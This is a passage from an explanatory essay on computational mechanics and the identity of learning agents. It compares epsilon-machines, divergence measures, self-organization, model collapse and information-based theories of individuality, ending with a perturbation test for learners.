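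Li and colleagues saw erasure only when they trained for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, and it affected only information that was needed neither to earn the reward nor to predict the next symbol. They also compared three Qwen models before and after post-training, again using sequences from hidden Markov processes as prompts. The peak R² for the belief states changed by at most 0.05.

A network's behaviour can change a great deal while its model of the source stays largely intact. After supervised fine-tuning, the network's decisions no longer differed between pasts that its model still distinguished. Activations can also change a great deal without affecting the outputs. When Li and colleagues shrank part of a network's activations and adjusted the next step to compensate, that part's share of the variation changed twentyfold to a hundredfold, but the outputs stayed exactly the same.

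Li and colleagues also group pasts by the decisions they lead to. This gives a rough picture of the machine that describes the network's behaviour, but it is not an epsilon-transducer, because the grouping is based on a single decision rather than all future outputs.

### Language models trained on generated text

The closest practical counterpart of structural drift is a series of language models, each trained on text from the one before. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that this can lead to model collapse, in which the outputs become less and less varied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages, in which rare outputs disappear first and the models later produce only a narrow range of text. Similarly, in structural drift, 0s can become rare before the Golden Mean machine loses a state.

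*RAG Collapse* (2026) traces model collapse partly to sampling error, the cause of structural drift. A language model can also fit its training text badly because it is too small or because training didn't find the best weights. Crutchfield and Whalen's theory has no counterpart to this poor fit.

Language models also differ from the learners in structural drift because they can train on old human text alongside the newest generated text. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), later studies suggest that collapse depends on how much human text remains in the training data and on how the models generate the rest. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of generated data can stop a model from generalising any better. These findings are compatible, since a model can stop improving without losing the variety it already has.

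Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study the problem mathematically, mixing a generator's past outputs into the examples it learns from. They show that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can help, but each can also fail. How far collapse affects the models that companies release is less clear, and *Dream machine* (2026) describes the published evidence as mixed as of mid-2026.

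Research on model collapse mostly measures the variety and quality of outputs. None of it appears to have reconstructed the states and transitions of successive language models, so it isn't known whether these models go through anything like a subspace jump.

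## Why the size of a change does not show when a new individual begins

If researchers reconstructed an epsilon-machine for every checkpoint of a network in training, they would have a long series of machines, many only slightly different from their neighbours. They would still need a rule for where one individual stops and another starts. Under the strictest rule, every new machine is a new individual, while under a milder rule the individual survives as long as its machine changes only a little.

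### The case for the strict rule

The strict rule works best where an individual is nothing more than its machine. Crutchfield and Görnerup (2006), in *Objects that make objects*, built a model of this kind to study how structure could have arisen before life. In their "finitary process soup", each individual is an epsilon-machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and writes another. The soup changes in two steps, repeated over and over:

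1. Pick two individuals at random and compose them. This means feeding the output of one into the other and finding the smallest machine that does both jobs at once.
2. Put the resulting machine into the soup in place of a randomly chosen individual.

For example, one machine turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Composing it with itself gives a machine that leaves every string unchanged. In some runs, Crutchfield and Görnerup also occasionally insert a random machine.

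*Primordial Evolution in the Finitary Process Soup* (Görnerup and Crutchfield, 2007) describes a soup of 100 individuals in which composition produced new types of machine and all but one of the original types disappeared. The individuals have no body apart from their function, and nothing in them corresponds to the difference between a gene and a protein or between data and a program. If an individual's machine changed, nothing would remain to make it the same individual, so it seems right to call the newcomers new individuals.

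However, each machine in the soup keeps the same states and transitions from when it enters until it leaves, and the soup evolves only by replacing one machine with another. The soup therefore contains no learners, so the strict rule's success there doesn't support applying it to learners.

### Copies

The soup also shows why copies are a problem for the strict rule. Crutchfield and Görnerup count individuals and types of machine separately. In their simplest soup, every machine has one state and up to four transitions, because it can read a 0 or a 1 and write a 0 or a 1. Excluding the machine with no transitions, this gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 types. A soup of 100,000 individuals drawn evenly from these types settled down to nine types. On average, more than 11,000 individuals then shared each machine, and removing one of them left the others in place.

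Some of these machines also copy themselves. Two individuals that leave every string unchanged produce a third that does the same. The third is a new individual, so having the same machine does not make them the same individual. Görnerup and Crutchfield's family tree of the soup records which types of machine descend from which, so it can't show which of several identical machines was the parent.

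Comparing outputs more carefully doesn't help show when a new individual begins. *Algorithms for Estimating Information Distance with Application to Bioinformatics and Linguistics* notes that the statistical distance between two sources can be zero even when the sequence from one leaves great uncertainty about the sequence from the other. Two fair coins, for example, have identical statistics, but the tosses of one don't help to predict the tosses of the other, and bending one leaves the other fair.

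Crutchfield and Görnerup's model contains another candidate for an individual, which they call a meta-machine. It is a set of machine types in which any two members compose to give a member, and every member is the product of some two members. Görnerup and Crutchfield's *Hierarchical Self-Organization in the Finitary Process Soup* adds that compositions must link all the members into one network. The nine surviving types form a meta-machine. Since each step replaces one machine in 100,000, a machine lasts 100,000 steps on average. The nine types were still present after a million steps, when the machine in each place in the soup had been replaced about ten times, so the meta-machine outlasted the machines that made it up.

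A meta-machine can also lose types. One example has three types: the first leaves every string unchanged, the second accepts only alternating strings and flips them, and the third accepts only alternating strings and leaves them unchanged. The first type arises only when two of its own members meet, so its share of a very large soup is squared in each generation. A starting share of 1/3 falls to 1/9 and then 1/81, and the other two types take over. In soups of 500 individuals, Görnerup and Crutchfield also saw a meta-machine of four types decay to two and finally to a single self-copying type. Under the strict rule, each of these changes would produce a new entity. One could equally describe each case as a single organization that shrank, and the model has no test for choosing between the descriptions.

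### Lessons

A defender of the strict rule can accept all this and keep only half of the rule, that one individual can't have different machines at different times, while allowing different individuals to share a machine. For learners, this half is the less plausible one. The coin learner that uses the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) changes its bias after every output, so if it is treated as a sequence of coins, it would become a new individual every time. A learner that adjusts p from 0.5 to 0.4 after a day of observation would also become a new individual.

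Learning requires one individual who first lacks an ability and later has it. If every lesson replaced the learner with a new individual, nobody would ever learn anything. Teaching a pupil arithmetic, for example, would only replace that pupil with a different one who was better at it.

The rule also gives odd results when a learner returns to an earlier machine. After the outputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the coin learner has a bias of 2/3, the same as after the first output. Under the full strict rule, the individual that ended at the second output exists again. Under the weaker half of the rule, the learner at the fourth output might be the earlier individual or a copy of it, and nothing in the machines would determine which.

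Describing the learner with the pairs (k, n) as states avoids these results, but the strict rule gives no reason to prefer that description.

### Measuring how much a machine has changed

The milder rule needs a measure of how large a change is. The simplest option is to compare the machines' topologies. *Enumerating Finitary Processes* (2010) shows how to list the topologies of finite epsilon-machines systematically, so an observer could in principle check whether Monday's and Friday's machines match the same entry. Another option is to compare the memory and randomness of the process, (C, h).

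The third measure is the divergence rate, which gives the cost of predicting one process with the machine of another. Huang and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Data Smashing 2.0*, explain the idea through data compression. A code designed for process P needs h bits per symbol on average to record P's outputs. A code designed for a different process, Q, needs more, and the extra bits are the divergence of P from Q:

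D(P‖Q) = (average bits per symbol with Q's code) − (entropy rate of P).

*Ziv-Merhav estimation for hidden-Markov processes* (2024) calls the first term the cross entropy rate. The divergence is also the rate at which an observer of P gains evidence against Q. At 0.1 bits per symbol, the observer gains about one bit of evidence every ten symbols, and each bit doubles the odds against Q.

The Golden Mean Process with p = 0.01 has two states, but a one-state coin can produce 0s at the same frequency, 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The coin's code uses the same number of bits for a 0 whatever came before, so its average length on the process is the entropy of the symbol frequencies, H(0.0099) = 0.08014 bits per symbol. The entropy rate of the process is H(0.01)/1.01 = 0.07999 bits per symbol. The divergence is therefore about 0.00014 bits per symbol, and an observer needs about 7,000 symbols for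 each bit of evidence that there are two states.

Now compare a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01 and one that lands heads with probability 0.99. They share a topology, both have a C of 0, and both have an entropy rate of 0.081 bits. But the divergence is

D = 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 log₂(0.99/0.01) = 0.98 log₂ 99,

or about 6.5 bits per symbol. A single toss usually makes one coin 99 times as likely as the other.

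Topology therefore distinguishes the Golden Mean Process from its near-twin but does not distinguish two almost opposite coins. The pair (C, h) does not distinguish the coins either, and it also fails to distinguish the Golden Mean Process from the Even Process. At even odds, these two processes have the same C and the same h, and both emit a 0 a third of the time. Yet each emits strings that the other never does, so an observer will eventually see a string that rules one of them out.

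The pair can also exaggerate a difference. Huang and Chattopadhyay give the example of a process that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.6. Its two states are equally likely, so C is 1 bit. If the probability falls to 0.501, C is still 1 bit, although the process is almost a fair coin, which has a C of 0. The divergence between this process and a fair coin is about 0.000003 bits per symbol.

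### Requirements for a good distance

The divergence rate tracks behaviour better than the other two measures, but it has a serious fault, which is that it depends on the direction of comparison. The divergence of the Golden Mean Process from the nearly identical coin is 0.00014 bits, but the divergence of the coin from the Golden Mean Process is infinite, because the coin gives two 0s in a row about once in 10,000 symbols and the Golden Mean machine assigns that event a probability of zero. The size of the change would then depend on whether the agent gained or lost the second state.

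Yang, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Measures of distinguishability between stochastic processes*, list what a better measure should do:

- It is never negative.
- It is the same in both directions.
- It is zero only if the processes are identical.
- It depends only on outputs, not on the model that an observer uses to describe them.
- It changes continuously when the probabilities of a process do.

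They propose the co-emission divergence rate, which meets all five requirements. It starts from the chance that the two processes, run independently, produce the same string of length L. This chance shrinks as L grows, and it shrinks faster if the processes favour different strings. The measure is the rate of this decline, corrected for how quickly two independent runs of the same process stop agreeing:

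R(P, Q) = −½ log₂[μ(P, Q)/√(μ(P, P) · μ(Q, Q))],

where μ is the factor by which the chance of agreement shrinks with each further symbol. For the two opposite coins, μ(P, Q) is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and two runs of the same coin agree with a factor of 0.9802. R is therefore about 2.8 bits per symbol.

| Pair of processes | Same topology | C (bits) | h (bits per symbol) | Divergence, each direction | Co-emission rate |
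|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Mean with p = 0.01; coin with the same share of 0s | No | 0.080; 0 | 0.080; 0.080 | 0.00014; infinite | 0.00000002 |
| Coins with heads at 0.01 and 0.99 | Yes | 0; 0 | 0.081; 0.081 | 6.5; 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Golden Mean and Even Process at even odds | No | 0.918; 0.918 | 0.667; 0.667 | Infinite; infinite | 0.18 |
| Repeats its last symbol with probability 0.501; fair coin | No | 1; 0 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.000003; 0.000003 | 0.000001 |

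Which change is largest even depends on the measure. The opposite coins are furthest apart by the co-emission rate, but the Golden Mean and Even Processes are furthest apart by the divergence rate.

The size of a change also depends on how the observer labels the symbols. If an observer swaps the names of heads and tails on one of the opposite coins, the two coins become identical. Yang and colleagues describe a version of their measure that tries every relabelling and keeps the smallest distance, which is zero for these coins. Suppose an agent now answers "yes" wherever it used to answer "no". Whether it has changed completely or not at all depends on whether the observer takes the words to have fixed meanings.

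For an agent with inputs, the distance also depends on its environment. Suppose an agent outputs 1 at every step except when it receives a certain question, which comes at random about once in a thousand steps. It used to answer 1 to that question with probability 0.01 and now does so with probability 0.99. The divergence is 6.5 bits per question but only 0.0065 bits per step, and it would be zero in an environment where the question never came up. Whether the agent is still the same individual should hardly depend on how often it receives the question.

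### Chains of small changes

Even with a perfect measure of distance, it would be difficult to decide where to set the milder rule's threshold. Suppose an individual survives any single change with a divergence of less than 0.01 bits per symbol, and the individual is a coin whose probability of heads rises from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The largest divergence among these 98 steps is 0.0056 bits, so the individual survives them all. It would not survive the same change made in one step, which has a divergence of 6.5 bits.

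Whether a new individual has begun also depends on how often the observer looks. If the coin's bias changes by 0.01 a day, an observer who checks daily finds the same individual throughout, while one who returns after 98 days finds a new one.

Adding up the divergences of the 98 steps doesn't help, because they total only 0.066 bits, one ninety-eighth of the divergence between the first coin and the last. If the steps were a tenth as large, the total would be a tenth of that. An individual could therefore change into its opposite with as small a total divergence as one likes. This is possible because the divergence rate doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Yang and colleagues don't require their measure to satisfy it either.

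A measure that obeyed the inequality would give a sensible total, but it would not remove the chain. Yang and colleagues' fifth requirement, continuity, lets us divide any gradual change of probabilities into steps smaller than any threshold. Continuity makes a measure useful for comparing processes, but it also means that a threshold on single steps can't keep very different machines apart. Topology isn't continuous and does give sharp boundaries, but it stays the same through all 98 steps.

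The alternative is to compare each machine with the original one. Suppose two machines belong to the same individual if the divergence of the earlier from the later is below 3 bits per symbol. Suppose also that a coin's chance of heads is 0.01 on Monday, 0.5 on Wednesday and 0.99 on Friday.

| Comparison | Divergence (bits per symbol) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.92 | Same individual |
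| Wednesday and Friday | 2.33 | Same individual |
| Monday and Friday | 6.50 | Different individuals |

Numerical identity can't work like this because it is transitive. If the Monday coin is the Wednesday coin, and the Wednesday coin is the Friday coin, then the Monday coin is the Friday coin. The problem doesn't come from the asymmetry of the divergence rate, because a threshold of 1 on the co-emission rates (0.24, 0.24 and 2.8) gives the same three results.

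The same problem appears when researchers estimate causal states from data. Exact equality of forecasts is transitive, so causal states divide all pasts into separate groups. With finite data, an algorithm can only test whether two forecasts differ significantly. One forecast may be close to a second, and the second close to a third, while the first and third clearly differ. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata*, acknowledge that their groups of pasts don't rest on a true equivalence relation. The groups depend on the order in which they process the pasts, so they randomize that order. With more data, the groups converge on the correct causal states. More data would not solve the problem for a learner whose machine really changes, because it would only allow more precise measurement of the differences between its machines.

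If an individual survived any change that was gradual enough, someone could turn one agent into a copy of another, a little at a time, without ever ending the first. The view still has some appeal, because people do change gradually, but it also implies that two different agents can be the same individual. Suppose a laboratory copies an agent and the copies then learn different things in small steps. A chain of small changes links each copy to the original. If such chains preserve identity, both copies are the original and, by transitivity, the same individual as each other.

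### Self-organization as a rise in complexity

Perhaps the origin of a change matters more than its size. An agent that works out a new strategy for itself seems to have a better claim to be the same agent than one that a trainer has rewritten. To use this criterion, we need to distinguish changes an agent makes to itself from changes someone else makes to it, and computational mechanics has a definition that nearly does this.

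In his doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, Shalizi defined self-organization as a self-generated increase in statistical complexity. Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger split this definition into two conditions in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*. A system has organized between two times if its statistical complexity is higher at the later time, and it has self-organized if some of that increase is not due to external agents.

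They tested the definition on cyclic cellular automata, grids of cells that each have one of four colours in a fixed cycle. At every step, a cell advances to the next colour if at least T of its eight neighbours already have that colour. From a random start, the grid behaves differently for each value of the threshold T:

- With T = 1, small regions oscillate without forming larger patterns.
- With T = 2, rotating spiral waves spread over the whole grid.
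- With T = 3, waves form, collide and break up, which the researchers call turbulence.
- With T = 4, blocks of solid colour form and stop changing.

To measure C at each moment, Shalizi and colleagues predicted what happens around each cell from the earlier states of the cells that could have influenced it. They grouped these local pasts into causal states. C is zero for a random grid, because the past of a cell's surroundings does not help predict what comes next. They expected C to rise to a steady level, highest for the spirals and second highest for the turbulence.

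The later study's results matched those of Shalizi and Shalizi, with C climbing to a plateau for every threshold in both. Shalizi and Shalizi had averaged ten runs for each threshold on 100 by 100 grids, while the later study averaged 30 runs on 300 by 300 grids. In the later study, the plateau was highest for T = 2, followed by 3, 4 and 1. The measure also separated the solid blocks from the local oscillations, which the researchers had found hard to rank by eye. For T = 3, C dipped slightly after its rise, when spirals broke up and their debris kept new ones from forming.

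These results support C as a measure of organization, but they don't test the condition about external agents. Nothing outside the grids acts on them once they start, so any rise in C has to come from the grids themselves.

### Dividing the rise between a learner and its lessons

A learner does receive structured input. For such systems, Shalizi and Shalizi write that there is "not yet any obvious way" to divide the rise between the input and the system's own dynamics. Shalizi and colleagues say they need such a method but lack one. Shalizi's notebook page *Self-Organization* (1997), last updated in April 2025, still lists the problem as open. He calls it "exorcising demons" and gives learning, with or without instruction, as an example.

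Some other measures don't separate order that comes from the system from order that comes from its environment. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) defines self-organization as one minus a process's entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and states that this definition doesn't make the distinction. An agent that outputs only 1s gets the top score, whether it settled into doing so on its own or a trainer forced it to.

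Shalizi and colleagues suggest two approaches. One is to treat the question as causal inference, as in a medical trial, with the input as the treatment and the rise in C as the response. The other is to replace the input with noise that has similar statistics and see how much the rise changes. Shalizi (2009) repeats the second proposal in the lecture *Quantifying Self-Organization*.

The noise test works in simple cases. Suppose an agent outputs fair coin tosses for a thousand steps and then, whatever its inputs, never outputs two 0s in a row. Its outputs become the Golden Mean Process with p = 0.5, and C rises from 0 to 0.918 bits. Replacing its inputs with noise makes no difference, so the rise comes from the agent.

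Suppose another agent also starts as a fair coin but imitates what it reads. After a long sample from the Golden Mean Process, it produces that process, and C again rises by 0.918 bits. If we replace the sample with independent symbols, a third of which are 0s, the agent becomes a coin with a C of 0, so by this test the whole rise comes from the sample. But if we keep the sample and give the agent no memory, it also ends up as a coin, so the whole rise depends on the agent's memory too. The two contributions add up to 1.836 bits, twice the actual rise. We can't divide the rise between the sample and the memory, just as we can't divide a rectangle's area between its length and its width. Most learning is like this, because a lesson affects only a learner that can take it in.

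*Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) argues that organisms can't exceed the complexity of the environment that selects them, and that the same limit applies to learned behaviour. This limit might help show when a new individual begins, but it concerns the total complexity a learner can reach, not how much of it came from the learner. It also can't be a general limit on C, since the cellular automata raise their C without any input.

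### Self-modification and retraining

Even with a way to divide the rise in C, the definition of self-organization would classify changes to an agent poorly, because it applies only when C goes up. A learner that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces C, and a coin whose bias goes from 0.01 to 0.99 leaves C at zero. Neither change would count as self-organization, even if the agent made it entirely by itself.

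The definition is also easy to satisfy when C does rise, because it requires only that some of the rise come from within the learner. Nearly all training would qualify, since the learner's own way of processing examples contributes something. Separating retraining from self-modification would require a minimum internal share, and that threshold would be as arbitrary as a threshold on distance.

In practice, C is also harder to estimate for a single learner than for a grid. A grid of 300 by 300 cells provides 90,000 local samples at every step, enough to estimate C while it is changing. A single learner provides only one symbol per step, so an observer would have to freeze it or run many copies of it under the same conditions.

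An observer can't tell from the machines alone where a change came from, because in structural drift a learner that teaches itself can produce the same series of machines as a line of teachers and students. The observer would also need a record of what passed between which systems.

It is also unclear whether the origin of a change should decide when a new individual begins. A good teacher can change how a pupil thinks without replacing the pupil. A program might write a completely different program, start it running and then delete itself. Most people would call the new program a successor, even though nobody from outside intervened. In a soup without random additions, every new machine comes from machines already there, yet each is still a new individual.

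## Tracing an individual by information and intervention

Comparing Monday's machine with Friday's leaves out what passed from the earlier agent to the later one. Two theories of individuality instead trace a particular system through time by the information it carries forward, so they can follow it even if its type of machine changes.

### Individuals that carry information into their future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They wanted a definition for biology that doesn't depend on cell membranes or reproduction. In many ant species, for example, most workers never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. In their theory, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as bodies contain cells.

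They measure the information carried forward by mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one quantity when one learns another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Divide everything one can measure into a system, with present state S, and its environment, with present state E. Let S′ be the system's next state. What S and E together reveal about S′ splits in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

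I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

A term such as I(S′; E | S) is the information that E adds for someone who already knows S. The upper line credits the system with everything its own state predicts and leaves the environment the rest. The lower line credits the environment before the system. Krakauer and colleagues take three of the four terms as measures:

- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), is what the system's state reveals about its next state, even if the environment contains the same information.
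- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is what the system's state adds for someone who knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), is what the environment adds for someone who knows the system.

Systems with a single random bit show how the measures come apart.

| System | A* (bits) | A (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its bit while the environment varies at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
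| Keeps its bit, and the environment always has the same bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips its bit whenever the environment's random bit is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the environment's random bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second system resembles a well-adapted organism, which has a lot of information about its surroundings. In the third, neither bit alone helps predict the next state, but the two together determine it. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their environment. The fourth is closer to a vortex sustained only by a temperature gradient. In an earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), a high nC is instead a sign that the observer has picked the wrong unit.

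The coin learner scores well on A*. Its state is the pair (k, n), the number of 1s and the number of outputs so far, and

A* = log₂(n + 2) − (average uncertainty about the next output).

This comes to 3.3 of a possible 4.1 bits after 15 outputs, and 9.3 of a possible 10 bits after 1,023 outputs. Under the strict rule, this learner would count as a new individual after every output, but by the measure A* it becomes more of an individual as it learns.

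A score of this kind measures how strongly something holds together, not whether it is still the same thing. *Community First Theory* applies related measures to *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after a division, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, as a community of eight cells consolidated, 27 per cent had become informationally closed, meaning that information about their siblings added almost nothing to predictions of their future. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. A cell's independence can therefore rise and fall during its life, but nobody would conclude that the cell had ceased to exist and come back.

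### Variables fixed in advance

To apply the measures, someone must also decide which variables belong to the system. There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment (*A coarse-graining account of individuality*). For 20 variables, that is over a million.

A* and A never fall when the system gains variables, so picking the division with the highest score doesn't work. An agent that keeps one random bit has an A* of 1 bit, and the same agent together with a stone that keeps another has an A* of 2 bits. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a penalty for size, but don't specify its form. nC can rise or fall as the system grows, because a larger system takes in some outside influences and is exposed to new ones. But it is zero for the whole universe, so nC alone can't pick out an agent. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order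 individuality in ecosystems* counts a group of species as an individual only if adding another species would make the group worse at predicting itself. This condition requires a measure that can fall as the group grows.

Even a good boundary consists of variables that someone chose before the history unfolded. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) illustrates the problem with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. One can list in advance the cells a glider will occupy at each step, but the list is wrong for any run in which the glider starts elsewhere or never forms. The same problem arises if someone moves a learner's parameters to another computer, because the variables that describe the first computer's memory no longer describe the learner.

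Biehl proposes that individuals are patterns of actual values spread over space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. The thesis works this out for two systems, each with only two variables and three time steps. The resulting patterns often overlapped, so one cell could belong to several individuals.

In 2006, Shalizi and others published a filter that uses computational mechanics to find gliders. It assigns a causal state to each cell at each moment, and gliders stand out in the result. But as Biehl notes, when two gliders collide and one comes out, the filter doesn't determine whether that glider is one of the original two or a new one.

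### Steps and chains

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) offers a theory that follows regions through time without fixing their location in advance. It covers deterministic cellular systems, in which each cell has finitely many possible states and a fixed rule computes its next state from the states of a finite set of cells.

The theory measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. K is defined for a single string, without the probabilities that Shannon's entropy requires, so the theory can deal with one history of one object.

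Take a region of cells at one moment, with content v, and a region at the next moment, with content v′. The two form a step if every new cell depends on some old cell and every old cell influences some new one. The cost of the step is

cost = max{K(v′ | v), K(v | v′)},

where both programs also receive the rule and the two times. K(v′ | v) measures what is new, K(v | v′) measures what has disappeared, and the larger of them is the cost. A chain is a series of steps, and its cost is that of its most expensive step.

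Chains can join regions whose contents have nothing visible in common. Suppose a rule moves a pattern one cell to the right at every step and swaps all its 0s and 1s. After 101 steps, a pattern 100 cells wide occupies none of its original cells, and every symbol is the opposite of what it was. A short program can still undo each step.

Linking regions by chains is transitive. If one chain leads from Monday's region to Wednesday's and another from Wednesday's to Friday's, and each step needs a program of length at most k, then joining them gives a chain from Monday's to Friday's with the same limit. But this way of linking regions is too permissive. A short program can rebuild a simple pattern, such as a solid block of 1s, from nothing, so even a chain with a low limit can lead from the block into empty space. Doubrovinski concludes that a chain can't make an individual without some evidence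 of what affects what.

### Transmission and separation

The evidence comes from interventions. An experimenter replaces the content of a region σ with some other content δ, leaves everything else unchanged, runs the rule forward, and looks at a later region τ. Let r(δ) be the resulting content of τ, and let z be everything the experimenter knows besides δ: the rule, the two times, the location of σ, and the content of all cells outside it.

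- σ transmits to τ at level k if a program of at most k bits can locate τ from z and, for at least three quarters of all possible δ, K(δ | r(δ), z) ≤ k.
- σ is separated from τ at level k if, for at least three quarters of all possible δ, I(δ : r(δ) | z) ≤ k.

Here I(x : y | z) = K(x | z) + K(y | z) − K(x, y | z), the counterpart of mutual information for single strings. In words, σ transmits to τ if one can work out from τ almost exactly what someone did to σ. The two are separated if one can learn almost nothing from τ about what was done to σ.

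A region of ten binary cells has 1,024 possible contents. If each leads to a different response, one can recover δ completely from the response. If the response shows only whether δ had an odd or even number of 1s, 512 contents lead to each response, and log₂ 512 = 9 bits are missing. Doubrovinski proves that for most perturbations this kind of counting agrees with K up to a constant.

A lineage at level k is a chain of cost at most k in which every stage transmits to every later stage at level k. The pattern that moves and swaps its symbols is a lineage, since one can trace any alteration of it forward through the swaps. A lineage can replace all of its content, as long as the new content still depends on the old in a recoverable way.

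Interventions can also distinguish exact copies, because changing one copy affects its future but not the other's. The strict rule can't distinguish them because they share a machine. Doubrovinski constructs two automata to show that observation can't replace intervention. In both, two copies of a pattern stay in place forever. In the first automaton, nothing ever moves. In the second, each cell has a second bit that travels to the right, but in the actual history all these bits are 0. If someone sets them to 1 in the left-hand copy, the change eventually reaches the right-hand copy. Because the two automata have identical histories, no machine inferred from those histories could distinguish them.

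Under the theory, lineages belong to the same individual at a given moment if perturbations can pass between them, directly or through other lineages. An individual splits when its lineages stop affecting one another, and two individuals fuse when their lineages begin to affect one another.

The result depends on k. At a low k, only nearly perfect transmission counts. At a k as large as the region's whole content, everything counts as transmitting to everything else, so no split remains. Doubrovinski measures a split's robustness by the range of k over which it holds, so individuality in this theory is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on choosing one correct threshold.

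### One square that becomes four

The main theorem concerns the parity rule on a square grid. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The history starts with any pattern of 0s and 1s inside a square of side q, with 0s everywhere else.

Doubrovinski follows four windows of the same size that leave the square in the four directions of the grid, at one cell per step. The theorem establishes that each window forms a lineage:

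- The content of each window always determines the original pattern, though it usually looks different.
- At every step that is a power of two and at least q, each window contains an exact copy of the pattern.
- From step q onwards, no change to one window ever affects another. Influence travels at one cell per step, so it can't catch up with a window that is moving away at that speed.

There is therefore one individual at the start and four at every step from q onwards. This holds for all thresholds from c up to q² − c′, where c and c′ are constants. The upper limit is close to q² because a window has q² binary cells and another window gives no information about a change to it, so describing the change takes about q² extra bits. For a square of side 10, the split happens by step 10, the four windows contain exact copies at steps 16, 32, 64 and so on, and the split holds for thresholds up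 to roughly 100 bits.

The count of four depends on choosing these four windows. For a square of side 4, Doubrovinski computed that sixteen windows of that shape determine the original at steps 12 and 20. Scattered regions can also determine it. For example, the outer halves of the east-going and west-going windows together determine the whole pattern, although they belong to different individuals. To exclude such combinations, the theory requires descendants to be connected and nearly as small as possible. Doubrovinski proves that, at large powers of two, every region that meets these requirements lies almost entirely in one of the four windows. It is still a conjecture that exactly four individuals exist at every step from q onwards without any choice of windows.

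The choice of starting square is also arbitrary, because the parity rule copies every pattern in the same way and provides no basis for treating this square as an individual instead of a larger or smaller one. A rule that singled out certain regions would probably need self-repairing membranes, and nobody has yet constructed a rule for which the theory provably selects the right regions.

Doubrovinski states that Anthropic's AI system Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. Doubrovinski proposed tracing descendants by information and directed the revisions.

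### The ship of Theseus

In the ship of Theseus puzzle, carpenters replace a ship's planks one by one. Someone stores the old planks and later builds a second ship from them. The puzzle is which ship is the original.

Doubrovinski treats this as a fission, in which one individual becomes two. Before any plank leaves the ship, a change to the ship affects both later ships, one through the hull and the other through the planks. Afterwards, a change to the stored planks affects only the reassembled ship, and a change to the hull affects only the repaired one. Each threshold gives a definite time for the split. Both ships descend from the original, and in this theory no further fact makes either of them the original.

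Tracing descent avoids the contradiction that arose when chains of small changes made two copies identical to one earlier agent and hence to each other, because two siblings can share a parent without being the same person. However, the theory no longer determines numerical identity once a lineage has branched.

The ship is only an illustration, and the result depends on how the carpenters work. If they copy each old plank, including its scratches, both the repaired ship and the reassembled ship inherit changes made to the original. If they use standard planks, each scratch is removed with the old plank, so after the last replacement the repaired ship shows no changes made to the original planks. In that case, by the definition of a lineage, only the reassembled ship continues the original.

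Standard planks also bring back an earlier problem with thresholds. Suppose the ship's content is 100 bits, each replacement erases one, and the threshold allows a loss of 10. The hull is then a lineage over any ten replacements but not over twenty, so transmission at a fixed level is not transitive, although linking by chains is.

### Comparison with other theories

Doubrovinski compares the theory of lineages with four alternatives. The first is the theory of Krakauer and colleagues. The second is information flow, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's measure of how much an intervention on one variable affects another. The third is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that identifies sets of elements that work as a unit. The fourth is autopoiesis, the idea that living things are networks that produce their own components.

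| Condition | Lineages | Information theory of individuality | Information flow | Integrated information | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells exact copies apart | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Allows complete turnover | Yes | No | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Represents fission and fusion | Yes | No | Not applicable | No | Unclear |
| Gives the same result after re-encoding | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
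| Uses both information and intervention | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Applies to a single history | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Finds the regions itself | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

Doubrovinski designed the theory to meet these conditions, so its column of yeses is expected. Doubrovinski calls the entries for the other theories provisional, and at least one is open to dispute. Biehl reads the 2014 version of the theory by Krakauer and colleagues as allowing an individual to exchange its variables from step to step, which would permit some turnover.

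### The perturbation test for a learner

Doubrovinski doesn't discuss learners, so what follows extends the theory. We treat the learner's stored parameters as the region. Just before an update, we replace them with other values and keep everything else the same, including the training data and any random numbers. We then run the update and see how much of the replacement we can recover from the new parameters.

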